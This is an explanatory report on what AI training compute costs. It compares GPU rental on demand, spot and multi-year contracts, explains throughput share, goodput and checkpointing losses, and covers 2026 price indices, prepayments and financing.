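# What AI training compute costs by cloud, contract, ownership and public subsidy, and who is priced out

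## What counts as a unit of training compute, and what does its price include?

Training compute is the arithmetic that computers perform while an AI model learns from data. A modern language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training passes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly at each step. The largest models need thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware and energy cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On that trend, the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

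A developer can rent a chip on demand, reserve it under contract, buy it, or get access to it through a public subsidy. With on-demand rental, a cloud company bills by the hour and the customer can stop at any time. Many companies also sell spot capacity, which is spare chips that they may take back at short notice. With a reserved contract, the customer agrees to pay for a fixed number of chips for between one month and five years, whether or not it uses them. Both kinds of rental are sold by hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and by neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips.

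An owner instead pays the full purchase price upfront, runs the machines, and charges part of that price to each period of use (the amortised cost). Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $800 million to acquire, while the training run cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy. A government may also own or rent chips and offer them to approved users free or below the market price. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which presents Turkish legal models, used MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer in Barcelona.

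People often say the most expensive of these routes costs three to ten times as much as the cheapest. Testing that figure requires a common unit, and the hourly price of a chip is a poor one.

### Chip, server, cluster and network

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many multiplications and additions at once. Most descend from graphics processing units, so they are called GPUs. The usual unit of sale is the GPU-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. The reference chip here is the H100, made by NVIDIA, the main supplier, because buyers and researchers have published so much about it.

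For training, the chips normally come in servers of eight. NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection, links the eight H100s at a speed NVIDIA states as 900 gigabytes per second per chip. One server is still too small for a large model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes Llama 3 405B, whose 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, and training also requires storing several more numbers for every parameter.

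Developers spread one model over a cluster, a large group of servers on a fast network. Meta's cluster for Llama 3 had about 24,000 chips, of which the run used up to 16,000. The chips were divided into eight pods of 3,072, each with 192 racks of two servers. The network between servers ran at 400 gigabits per second, roughly a tenth of the speed of NVLink, which connects chips within a server. It could carry full traffic from every chip at once inside a pod, but had only a seventh of that capacity between pods. Meta's engineers therefore kept the heaviest exchanges inside a server and sent across the building only traffic that could tolerate delay.

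The network matters because training is synchronous. Each chip works on its own part of a step and then exchanges results with the others, so none can go far ahead. One slow chip can hold up thousands, and one broken chip may force the whole job to restart. Thousands of H100s in servers without such a network are therefore a different product from a cluster, even at the same hourly price. Cottier and colleagues attribute on average 44% of a cluster's amortised hardware and energy cost to the chips, 29% to the rest of the server and 17% to the network between servers.

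In newer machines, NVLink joins 72 chips in a rack instead of eight. The start-up Reflection AI trained its Beam model on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips in such racks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the run used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack, and the other eight did low-priority work while serving as spares. A buyer of whole racks therefore pays for 12.5% more chips than such a training job uses.

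### FLOP and throughput share

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU AI Act, describes how to estimate that total from either the model's parameters or the hardware.

Beam's training compute can be estimated from the model or from the hardware. Each token takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter. The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes about twice that. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The training ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, each with a peak speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second. At peak speed throughout, the chips would have performed 26 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times as much.

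Two losses explain almost all of the difference. The chips averaged 18% of peak speed while training, and only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the final model. Multiplying by both shares brings the hardware count to 3.6 × 10^24, within 10% of the other estimate.

The 18% is the throughput share, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is also called "model FLOPs utilization", or MFU. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) defines it as the FLOP per second that the model mathematically requires, divided by the chips' combined peak speed, so calculations repeated to save memory don't count. The 77% is goodput, a form of utilisation that measures the share of available chip-hours in which chips do useful work. The paper's formula for usable FLOP is peak speed × number of chips × time × throughput share × goodput.

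Peak speed also depends on the number format. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, the 16-bit format common in training, with an asterisk because the figure assumes sparsity. In that mode, which ordinary training seldom uses, the chip skips multiplications by zero. The dense peak, without sparsity, is half as high, at 989 trillion. *Mecellem Models* and *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, both measure against the dense peak.

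A throughput share can therefore mislead if the peak it is measured against isn't stated. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) followed a 6,144-chip run for about 30 days. When engineers switched the run from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit formats to BF16 alone, the reported share rose because the peak in the denominator fell, while the speed of the run barely changed.

Reported shares of peak performance on the H100 vary widely, even when calculated against the same peak. *Deep Ignorance* reports 56% on 128 chips, while Meta reached 38% to 43% on 8,000 to 16,000. The Mecellem developers got about 20% on MareNostrum 5 with up to 400 chips, so scale alone does not explain the differences. Adding chips can still lower the share. In *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), ByteDance's share fell from 32.5% to 27.9% as it spread a fixed amount of work per step over more chips. Model design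 and the stage of training also matter. Beam's share dropped from a steady 21% in the main run to 7.7% in a later stage with very long texts.

### Effective price

The effective price divides all the money spent by the useful training obtained. It takes two forms:

(a) price per useful GPU-hour = total spending ÷ useful chip-hours

(b) price per FLOP = price per GPU-hour ÷ (peak FLOP per second × 3,600 × throughput share)

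Formula (a) includes hours that the buyer pays for but loses, along with any charges beyond the chips. Formula (b) converts hours into arithmetic operations; 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Using the result of (a) as the price per GPU-hour in (b) accounts for both kinds of loss.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an H100 price of $2.82 per GPU-hour for January 2026, a blend of hyperscaler, neocloud and marketplace rates. At its dense peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the chip would perform 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. At the 41% of peak that Meta reported on 16,384 H100s, it performs 1.46 × 10^18. Compute at that rate costs $1.93 per 10^18 FLOP, or $1.93 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

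Renting a thousand chips for 30 days buys 720,000 GPU-hours for about $2.03 million. If a tenth of those hours is lost to failures, only 648,000 are useful. Each useful hour then costs $3.13 by formula (a), and the price rises to $2.15 per 10^18 FLOP by formula (b). The increase is 11% rather than 10% because the whole bill is divided among the remaining nine-tenths of the hours.

| Throughput share on an H100 at $2.82 per hour | Price per 10^18 FLOP, no hours lost | Price per 10^18 FLOP, a tenth lost |
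|---|---|---|
| 100% (dense peak, which no run reaches) | $0.79 | $0.88 |
| 56% (*Deep Ignorance*, 128 chips) | $1.41 | $1.57 |
| 41% (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 16,384 chips) | $1.93 | $2.15 |
| 20% (*Mecellem Models*, up to 400 chips) | $3.96 | $4.40 |

The 56% run and the 20% run use the same chip at the same hourly price, but the price per FLOP is 2.8 times higher in the 20% run. That difference is nearly as large as the low end of the range people quote for price differences between routes. The throughput share depends mostly on the user's model and software, which the user can take from one supplier to another, so a fair comparison of routes holds the share constant unless one supplier's network is plainly worse. The run with the lowest price per FLOP is also not always the best buy. When Sarkar and colleagues searched for the best model to train on a fixed budget of GPU-hours, the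 design with the lowest predicted error was not the one that performed the most FLOP.

Losing a tenth of the time is realistic for a well-run cluster. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours, and still kept more than 90% of the time productive. About three-quarters of the unplanned interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Reflection's productive share was 77% over the whole run, counting 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes, and 92.3% in the final fifth, after a set of fixes. In the H100 example, 77% useful time gives a price of $2.51 per 10^18 FLOP.

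Restarts also slow training in a way that goodput doesn't measure. Beam's training resumed a median of 9.7 minutes after an interruption but then needed another 34 minutes to regain 90% of its normal speed. Reflection counted that slow recovery in the throughput share, which is why the run averaged 18% rather than the 21% it reached at steady speed. Multiplying goodput by the throughput share is correct only if each loss is counted in just one of them.

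Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for large clusters, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first network link failure within half an hour if each link failed on average once in five years.

### Why a bare hourly price cannot be compared

A quote of two dollars for an H100 leaves out most of what determines the effective price, beginning with the form of the chip. A marketplace may list two different NVIDIA products as "H100", a version built for eight-chip servers and a single card for ordinary servers. The single card's peak speed is 24% lower, its memory is 40% slower, and its NVLink connection runs at 600 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

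Comparing chip generations is harder still. The B300, the chip in Beam's racks, has 2.3 times the dense peak of an H100, so at an equal hourly price it would be much cheaper per unit of peak compute. But faster chips tend to achieve a smaller share of their peak. *MegaScale-MoE* reports this pattern across several NVIDIA chips and attributes it partly to memory that does not keep pace with the processor.

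A quoted price may or may not include storage, CPUs, network traffic and technical support. SemiAnalysis publishes a calculator that adds these items, along with the cost of setup and lost time. Its worked example is a 4,096-GPU cluster rented for a 30-day month from three kinds of supplier, which the firm rates for quality. The GPUs alone cost $1.84 per GPU-hour at a "gold" neocloud, $2.00 at a "silver" neocloud and $2.18 at a hyperscaler. With the other items included, the prices are $1.88, $2.10 and $2.37. The hyperscaler's premium over the gold neocloud grows from 18% to 26%, and the largest reason is a support charge of about $321,000 a month. These are modelled bills based on SemiAnalysis' assumptions about reliability, and a customer who needs no support contract would see a smaller gap.

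The price also depends on the length of the commitment and when the customer pays. In January 2026, the SemiAnalysis index stood at $2.82, while the middle half of the H100 contract prices that the firm reports ran from $1.50 to $2.05. Those contract prices assume that the customer pays a quarter of the contract in advance. They also changed quickly. The same range was $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025 and had risen to $2.10 to $2.70 by April 2026.

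## What does it cost to rent chips by the hour?

Renting on demand is usually the most expensive way to get a chip. In October 2026, the on-demand list price of an H100 ranged from about $4 per GPU-hour at smaller neoclouds to $6.88 at Amazon Web Services. Microsoft Azure listed the same chip at $12.29 in July.

### List prices

The neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand prices by 17% to 21% on 1 October 2026. According to Asianet Newsable (2026), the H100 went from $3.85 to $4.50 per GPU-hour, the H200 from $4.50 to $5.40, the B200 from $7.15 to $8.50 and the B300 from $7.85 to $9.50. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the B200 and B300 belong to Blackwell, the next generation of NVIDIA chips.

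Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* also lists spot capacity, which the company calls preemptible, from $0.79 per GPU-hour for the H100 and H200 and from $0.99 for the B200 and B300. These are minimums, and the actual price can change every 15 minutes. In June, when Nebius still charged a fixed spot price, the price tracker *Nebius GPU rental pricing* (2026) listed an H100 at $2.15, 44% below the on-demand rate.

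CoreWeave quotes prices for whole servers. Its *Instance Pricing* listed a server of eight H100s at $49.24 an hour, eight H200s at $50.44 and eight B200s at $68.80, and CloudZero (2026) gives the same rates for 2026. A later CoreWeave list has the B200 server at $115.04, 67% more, and the B300 server at $150.40. Spot prices on the later list are about a third of those rates, at $40.08 and $43.20 per server.

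The AWS and Azure prices come from Spheron (2026), which rents out GPUs and gains if its rivals look expensive. Cantech's *Why GPU Cloud Pricing Is So Confusing in 2026* (2026) gives the same prices, but Cantech is also a vendor.

| On-demand list price per GPU-hour | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | $12.29 | – | – | – | 20 July 2026 |
| AWS | $6.88 | – | – | – | 12 October 2026 |
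| CoreWeave, earlier list | $6.16 | $6.31 | $8.60 | – | 2026 |
| CoreWeave, later list | – | – | $14.38 | $18.80 | 2026 |
| Nebius | $4.50 | $5.40 | $8.50 | $9.50 | from 1 October 2026 |
| Spheron | $4.22 | – | – | – | 29 October 2026 |
| Runpod | $3.99 | – | – | – | 12 October 2026 |

The Runpod price is for the version of the H100 made for eight-chip servers. Runpod listed the single card at $2.89 an hour, but its peak speed is 24% lower, so the two cost nearly the same per unit of peak compute.

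On a rented H100, 10^18 FLOP cost $3.08 at Nebius, $4.71 at AWS and $8.42 at Azure, assuming the chip ran at 41% of its peak throughput, the share Meta reported for Llama 3. Nebius charged 2.1 times as much per hour for its newest chip, the B300, as for its oldest, the H100. The B300 has 2.3 times the dense peak, so its arithmetic was no more expensive, although newer chips tend to reach a smaller share of their peak.

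### Why hyperscalers list higher prices

Part of the hyperscaler's price covers services around the chip. Pulse, which publishes a price index for hyperscalers, says they offer worldwide data centres, service guarantees, compliance certifications, and integrated storage, networking and machine-learning services. A laboratory that wants a few hundred chips for a month may need almost none of these, though a bank or a hospital may need them all.

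Ordinary processors and memory also come with the chip. Nebius supplies 16 virtual processors and 200 gigabytes of memory with each H100. At the rates Nebius has charged since October for AMD processors and memory without a GPU, that bundle would cost about $1.14 an hour, a quarter of the H100 price. But neoclouds include such a bundle too, so it explains little of the price difference between them and the hyperscalers.

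Billing by the server raises costs mainly for small users, because training jobs that fill whole servers leave no chips unused. Spheron points out that a team needing two H100s at CoreWeave must pay for eight. On CoreWeave's earlier list, that works out to $24.62 an hour for each chip the team uses.

These services cannot explain why prices differ between hyperscalers. Azure's July price was 79% above AWS's October price for a similar product. List prices at this level are partly a starting point for negotiation, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) warns that buyers do not necessarily pay the posted price. Azure roughly fits Pulse's claim that hyperscalers charge several times as much as neoclouds, but AWS charged only 1.5 times as much as Nebius and 12% more than CoreWeave for an H100.

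### How providers set on-demand prices

According to SemiAnalysis, a provider normally sets a fixed on-demand price and then watches how much of its capacity customers rent. It cuts the price if too many chips stand idle, and raises it if every chip is busy and it expects demand to survive an increase. A provider's price therefore stays flat for months and then changes suddenly.

Nebius followed this pattern. Its H100 cost $3.85 an hour in June and the same at the end of September. An earlier version of Nebius's documentation lists the B300 at $6.10, so its price rose 56% to $9.50 in at least two steps.

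Between price jumps, the market adjusts through availability. SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out in February, March and April 2026. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s early in the year, half of the providers it asked had none left. Customers who already had on-demand servers kept them through price increases because they doubted they could get them back, and some sublet part of what they held. Newcomers could not rent at the posted prices in those months, so those prices were a poor guide to what a chip would cost them.

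### What the price indices measure

Several companies now publish indices of GPU rents, and their figures differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two of them. On 16 October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour. The median advertised on-demand rate for that week, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53, or 29% higher.

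The indexes differ mainly in what they count. A median of advertised rates gives nearly equal weight to every provider, including those whose chips nobody rents at the posted price. The transaction index gives more weight to large rentals, which tend to involve cheaper sellers and customers who negotiate. The two also cover different periods, and EconoTimes warns against comparing them directly.

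Other indices differ in their sources. ICE, an exchange operator, and Ornn, a start-up, plan futures contracts on GPU rents and describe Ornn's index as the first to use only completed transactions. Silicon Data, a competitor, combines about 100 sources, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. CF Benchmarks (2026) covers on-demand H100s at neoclouds only, while Pulse takes the median price of four hyperscalers and excludes other providers. S&P Global Energy has begun daily price assessments of the H100, H200, B200 and B300 in the United States, with separate prices for on-demand and interruptible service.

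How an index combines prices matters as much as where it gets them. The SemiAnalysis composite is an hourly weighted mean that gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. It rejects implausibly large jumps and temporarily reuses a provider's last price when a new one is missing. This keeps one faulty listing from moving the index, but it favours sellers whose posted prices rarely change. From October 2025 to March 2026, the H100 composite stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 an hour, while the one-year contract price in SemiAnalysis' own survey rose from $1.70 to $2.35.

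"Spot price" has two meanings in this market. Commodity traders use "spot" for immediate delivery at today's price, and Ornn's spot index appears to use the word in that sense. Cloud companies use it for capacity they can take back. The spot price of $8.77 for a B200 in a market report and the spot price of $5.01 on CoreWeave's list are therefore for different products.

The publishers also have commercial interests. Newcomer reports that Ornn brokers GPU capacity as well as measuring its price, while Silicon Data sells only data. The CME exchange plans to offer futures on Silicon Data's indices but missed its planned start date of 5 October 2026. Regulators had not approved those futures or the contracts on Ornn's index by then. In its consultation on such contracts, the US regulator may have to decide whether GPU rental is standardised enough to trade like oil.

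### The rise during 2026

Ornn's data show the sharpest increase. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, reports that Ornn's B200 index rose from $2.31 per GPU-hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. *How Large is the AI Circle?* (Tunguz, 2026) puts it at $8.77 on 20 October, 3.8 times the March level. The H100 price rose later, and Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported in late May that Ornn's H100 price had risen 63% in a month.

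Silicon Data shows a much smaller rise for the B200, from just under $5 at the start of the year to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August, as reported in *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. In the same series, the H100 went from just under $2 to nearly $3. Both companies found that rents rose, but their estimates of the B200's increase differ widely, from roughly 15% to more than double.

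The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published two comparisons based on Ornn's data. Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*, wrote that every chip in the series cost more to rent in late October than in January, even the A100, which dates from 2020. He then compared current rents with a straight line that falls to zero over six years, the life that many companies assume for their chips, and found rents 9% to 143% above it. The second comparison doesn't show that rents rose, because the line keeps falling and a chip whose rent had not changed since January could still be above it.

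The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives the rise since January as 143% for the H200 and 9% for the A100. Those figures are the ends of Sternstein's range for the depreciation comparison, so the article seems to have taken them from the wrong chart. Asianet Newsable reports the rises since January separately from the depreciation comparison, as 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100.

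The price could have risen 35% over ten months and 63% in a single month if it had fallen first. The Russian article describes such a fall, to about 23% below the January level. Sternstein also concedes that H100 and A100 rents have been below the depreciation line for longer than they have been above it. His firm has a financial interest in the story, since its crypto fund led Ornn's first large funding round.

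The reasons for the rise are less certain. SemiAnalysis attributes it mostly to demand for running models, especially software agents that write code and services that generate images and video. Supply also tightened as memory prices rose sharply early in the year, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators postponed or abandoned new clusters. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Tunguz links the jumps in B200 prices to the release of new models, but companies release models so often that almost any jump would fall close to a release.

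On 28 November 2026 the H100 was still by far the cheapest of the four chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly prices of $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. The H200 cost more than twice as much as the H100 but has the same peak speed, so the extra money buys memory, which is most valuable for running large models. The peak compute that an H100 supplied for $2.95 cost about $4.77 on a B300. This fits SemiAnalysis' remark that H100s can be the best value for training.

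In the November figures, Nebius also listed the H100 at $4.50, well above the market reading, and the B200 at $8.50, well below it. The B200 was a bargain if a buyer could find one available at that price, while H100 buyers had reason to shop around.

### Spot capacity and interrupted training

Spot servers have much lower hourly rates, but the provider can take them back, and the customer still pays for any work lost. According to CloudZero, CoreWeave charged $19.71 an hour for an eight-chip H100 server on spot, or $2.46 per GPU-hour, compared with $6.16 per GPU-hour on demand.

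To limit the work lost in an interruption, training programs regularly save a checkpoint to permanent storage. The checkpoint contains the model's parameters and the other numbers the program needs to continue. After an interruption, the program loads the latest checkpoint on a new server and repeats the work done since it was saved. The customer therefore pays for the time spent saving checkpoints, restarting and repeating work.

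Let T be the hours from one save to the next, s the hours each save takes, R the hours a restart takes and M the average number of hours between interruptions. Saving takes up s/T of the time. An interruption falls, on average, halfway between two saves, so it costs T/2 hours of repeated work plus R hours of restarting, once every M hours. This gives

useful share ≈ 1 − s/T − (T/2 + R)/M

effective price = spot price ÷ useful share

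Suppose a provider reclaims a server every ten hours on average, the program saves once an hour, each save takes three minutes and each restart takes half an hour. Saving then takes 5% of the time. Each interruption loses an hour on average, half to the restart and half to redoing unsaved work, which takes up another 10%. That leaves 85% of the time for useful work and makes the effective price $2.89 per GPU-hour, still less than half the on-demand price. Half an hour is a reasonable assumption for the restart, given how slowly Reflection's Beam run regained its speed after interruptions.

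Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost at each interruption. The total loss is smallest when the interval between saves is T = √(2sM), which in this example is exactly one hour. Saving every 15 minutes or every four hours would raise the loss from 15% to 26%, and the effective price to $3.34.

A single server is the easy case. Large runs are synchronous, so losing one server stops all of them, and the customer keeps paying for the rest while they wait. If the provider reclaims servers independently, a run on sixteen servers faces interruptions sixteen times as often as a run on one. At that rate the simple formula no longer works, partly because a new interruption can arrive during a restart. For interruptions that arrive at random at a steady average rate, the exact expression is

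useful share = (T − s) ÷ [M × e^(R/M) × (e^(T/M) − 1)]

The table applies it to the same example, with the save interval adjusted to each size and a replacement server always available at once.

| Servers (chips) | Average time between interruptions | Time between saves | Useful share | Effective price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (8) | 10 hours | 60 minutes | 86% | $2.86 |
| 4 (32) | 2.5 hours | 30 minutes | 67% | $3.70 |
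| 8 (64) | 75 minutes | 21 minutes | 50% | $4.94 |
| 16 (128) | 38 minutes | 15 minutes | 29% | $8.41 |

With 128 chips, the effective hourly price of spot is higher than the on-demand price of $6.16, even though the listed spot rate is 60% lower. The result depends heavily on how often the provider reclaims servers. If it reclaimed each one every hundred hours, the sixteen-server run would spend 81% of its time on useful work, for an effective price of $3.03. Even then, a run on 2,048 servers, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 run, would lose a server about every three minutes and make no progress.

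Two of the assumptions have opposite effects. A provider that needs capacity for another customer may take back many servers at once, which causes fewer separate interruptions but a longer wait for replacements. Software that can keep running on fewer servers reduces the loss, but it has to redistribute the model and data each time it loses servers.

A large run also needs servers linked by fast connections, which spot rental does not guarantee. Spot therefore suits small experiments, adjustments to existing models and other jobs that fit on one or a few servers.

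The discount depends on spare capacity. When chips are scarce, a contract customer keeps paying the price agreed months earlier, and an on-demand customer who already has a server keeps it at the posted rate. New customers compete for the few remaining chips, and the spot price can rise. SemiAnalysis reported customers competing in early 2026 to pay $14 per GPU-hour for B200 spot capacity at AWS, at a time when Ornn's index for the same chip had been as low as $2.31. If those customers had lost time at the same rate as the single server in the table, their effective price would have been about $16.30.

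## What do buyers pay on contracts of one to five years?

Most GPU rental is on contracts of six months or longer, at privately negotiated prices. A one-year contract for H100s cost about $2.65 per GPU-hour in May 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated July prices for the GB300, a Blackwell chip like those in the Beam cluster, at about $6.75 on a one-year contract and $4.00 on a six-year contract.

### Who buys at each length

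According to SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts meet extra demand from customers that are not AI labs and from large buyers that need more than they have reserved. Smaller labs and AI start-ups usually sign for one to three years, though some now commit for more than four to be sure of supply. Inference providers, which run finished models for customers, would rather go without chips than sign for more than a year.

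The largest labs dominate contracts of four to five years. They reserve whole data centres, and a typical deal covers 50 or 100 megawatts of power. Fifty megawatts can run about 24,000 GB300 chips, which would cost $4.2 billion to rent for five years at $4.00 per chip per hour. The lab helps choose the storage, network and ordinary processors. It often rents bare metal, meaning servers without the provider's cloud software, because its own engineers can manage them.

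The labs also leave less compute for other buyers. They have been renewing their H100 and H200 contracts instead of returning the chips, in some cases at the rate they agreed two or three years earlier. In May 2026, Anthropic leased compute from a competitor, xAI, in a deal that Contrary Research (2026) values at tens of billions of dollars.

### The one-year price of an H100

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers every month and publishes the 25th-to-75th percentile range of the prices they report. It checks the answers against completed transactions, including a few it arranged itself. The index value, which matches the middle of the range, rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* gives about $2.65 for May.

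The same survey has on-demand prices, so it shows how much a buyer saved by committing for a year.

| H100, middle of the surveyed range | On demand | One-year contract | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | $3.90 | $2.35 | 40% |
| July–September 2024 | $3.45 | $2.30 | 33% |
| April–June 2025 | $2.75 | $1.95 | 29% |
| October 2025 | $2.60 | $1.70 | 35% |
| January 2026 | $2.60 | $1.78 | 32% |
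| March 2026 | sold out | $2.35 | – |
| April 2026 | sold out | $2.40 | – |

For most of this period, contracts saved buyers about a third compared with on-demand prices. After on-demand chips sold out in February 2026, buyers had reason to sign contracts mainly to secure chips.

The index has some weaknesses. SemiAnalysis brokers GPU rentals and advises lenders to neoclouds, and many of the people it surveys sell compute and benefit from talk of rising prices. Sources in China quoted in TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) thought prices had risen by less than the 40% people were discussing since October, though they may have meant the Chinese market. Index prices are also based on a quarter paid in advance, but some sellers now demand far more, which raises the true cost above the index price.

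Providers reported further increases after May. CoreWeave's prices rose 25% in July and another 10% before the end of September, a combined increase of 37.5%, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). The company also said that rents for its older A100- and H100-generation chips had risen 30% to 50% in a quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

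If the whole market had followed CoreWeave's pricing for older chips, a one-year H100 contract would have cost between $3.45 and $3.98 by the autumn. EconoTimes reports only $2.74 for completed neocloud rentals in mid-October. CoreWeave may charge more than its competitors, or the transaction index may include many customers on older terms. The price of a new one-year contract in late 2026 is therefore uncertain by more than a dollar.

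### What a longer commitment saves

The best evidence on longer terms is a model of neocloud finances in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026). In the model, a GB300 costs $6.75 on a one-year contract and about $4.00 at a fixed price for six years, 41% less.

Much of that difference reflects an expected fall in prices rather than a true discount. Newer chips do more work for the same money, so in the model the one-year price of a GB300 falls every year. If it fell by about 22% a year, it would average $4.00 over six years, and a customer renewing annually would pay the same in total as one who signed for the whole period. The authors expect the average of the one-year prices to be slightly higher than the six-year price, because the provider wants compensation for the risk that rents fall faster than expected.

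Longer contracts have lower hourly prices but much higher total costs. One GB300 costs about $59,000 for a year at $6.75 an hour and $210,000 for six years at $4.00. A lab that needs chips for a three-month training run saves nothing by signing for six years unless it can use or sublet the chips for the rest of the term.

The saving is much smaller in Chinese price quotes. In September 2026, a seller near Shanghai offered H100 servers at 84,000 yuan a month each, fixed for five years, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*. In October, a lease in north-west China with a one-year minimum was offered at 87,000 yuan, according to the same publisher's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*. Assuming eight chips to a server and seven yuan to the dollar, both come to a little over $2 per GPU-hour, and the five-year price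 is only 3% lower. Both are asking prices, and they come from different regions. Sellers who expected rents to fall quickly would probably have offered a larger discount for a five-year commitment.

### What a buyer must bring

Paying more than 20% of a contract's value before using the chips was once unusual on contracts of over four years, but smaller labs now agree to it. By July 2026, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds still offering one-year rentals, and some of these wanted full payment in advance.

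Contracts with prepayments made up more than 90% of the contract value Nebius signed between July and September, according to Zacks' *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026). The prepayments covered more than 100% of the capital spending needed to serve those contracts, up from 50–60% a quarter earlier. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026) reports that Nebius expects to recover its investment on comparable contracts of one to three years in 19 months. If that calculation counts only revenue, a prepayment that covers the whole investment equals about 19 months' rent, or just over half the rent on a three-year contract.

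Paying early raises the real price because the customer loses the use of the money. If money costs the customer 10% a year, paying a quarter of a one-year contract in advance adds 1.4% to the price compared with paying at the end of each month, and paying all of it in advance adds 5.5%. Paying half of a three-year contract in advance adds 8%. The real price rises further if the customer pays on signing and then has to wait for the chips. Deals that Nebius signed between April and June were due to start in the last weeks of the year, according to Euronext (2026).

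A customer who pays in advance is also, in effect, lending to the provider, and may not get the money back if the provider fails before it delivers the chips. CoreWeave (2026) expected to receive about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. It had lost $709 million in the previous quarter and had about $47 billion of debt.

A provider that buys chips for a five-year customer needs assurance that the customer will keep paying for all five years. Large technology companies can offer their credit rating as assurance, but a start-up has to find a guarantor, prepay more, or accept a shorter contract at a higher price.

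Some of the largest neoclouds stopped selling single servers in early 2026. The Chinese offer at 84,000 yuan per server per month was for 128 servers, which the seller would not split. Over five years, that order would total about 645 million yuan (about $90 million) for 1,024 chips. That is a small cluster for frontier training, since Meta used up to 16,000 H100s for Llama 3.

Prepayment in China can be smaller. A data centre in Guizhou offered H200 servers at a fixed price for five years, with a two-month deposit and rent due two months at a time. The buyer needs about four months' rent at the start, or 7% of the contract's total.

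The customer pays the agreed price for the whole term even if the market price falls. Based on the midpoints of SemiAnalysis' ranges, someone who rented H100s one year at a time from April 2023 would have paid about $3.05 in the first year, $2.35 in the second and $1.95 in the third, an average of $2.45. A three-year contract at the first year's price would have cost 24% more.

The risk has paid off since October 2025. A customer who signed a one-year contract that month at $1.70 was paying 36% less in May than one who had just signed. Some buyers now want long contracts mostly to protect themselves against further price increases, and that demand is one reason providers can insist on prepayment.

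### How a strong customer makes borrowing cheaper

Neoclouds usually borrow 70–80% of the cost of a cluster. To set the amount, a lender divides the cash the cluster is expected to generate in each period by the interest and repayments due. For the Nvidia-backed loans described below, lenders want a ratio of at least 1.3, so that a cash shortfall does not immediately cause a default.

The interest rate a cloud provider pays depends on its customer. If a large technology company signs a five-year contract and must pay whether or not it uses the chips, the lender is mostly taking the risk that this company fails. Nishball and colleagues report that CoreWeave's five-year bonds, which no particular contract secures, yielded about 10%, while CoreWeave paid 5.9% on the fixed-rate part of an $8.5 billion loan backed by a contract with Meta. Meta's own bonds yielded about 5.0%, so lenders charged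 only 0.9 percentage points extra for the risk that CoreWeave would fail to build or run the cluster.

Interest matters to the rental price because a cluster costs so much to buy. In the same model, raising the cost of borrowing from 5.62% to 10% reduces the provider's pre-tax profit from 14.8% of revenue to 5.4%. To restore its margin, the provider would have to charge about 11% more, for example $4.44 instead of $4.00. The customer's credit rating therefore affects the price, but much less than the length of the contract does.

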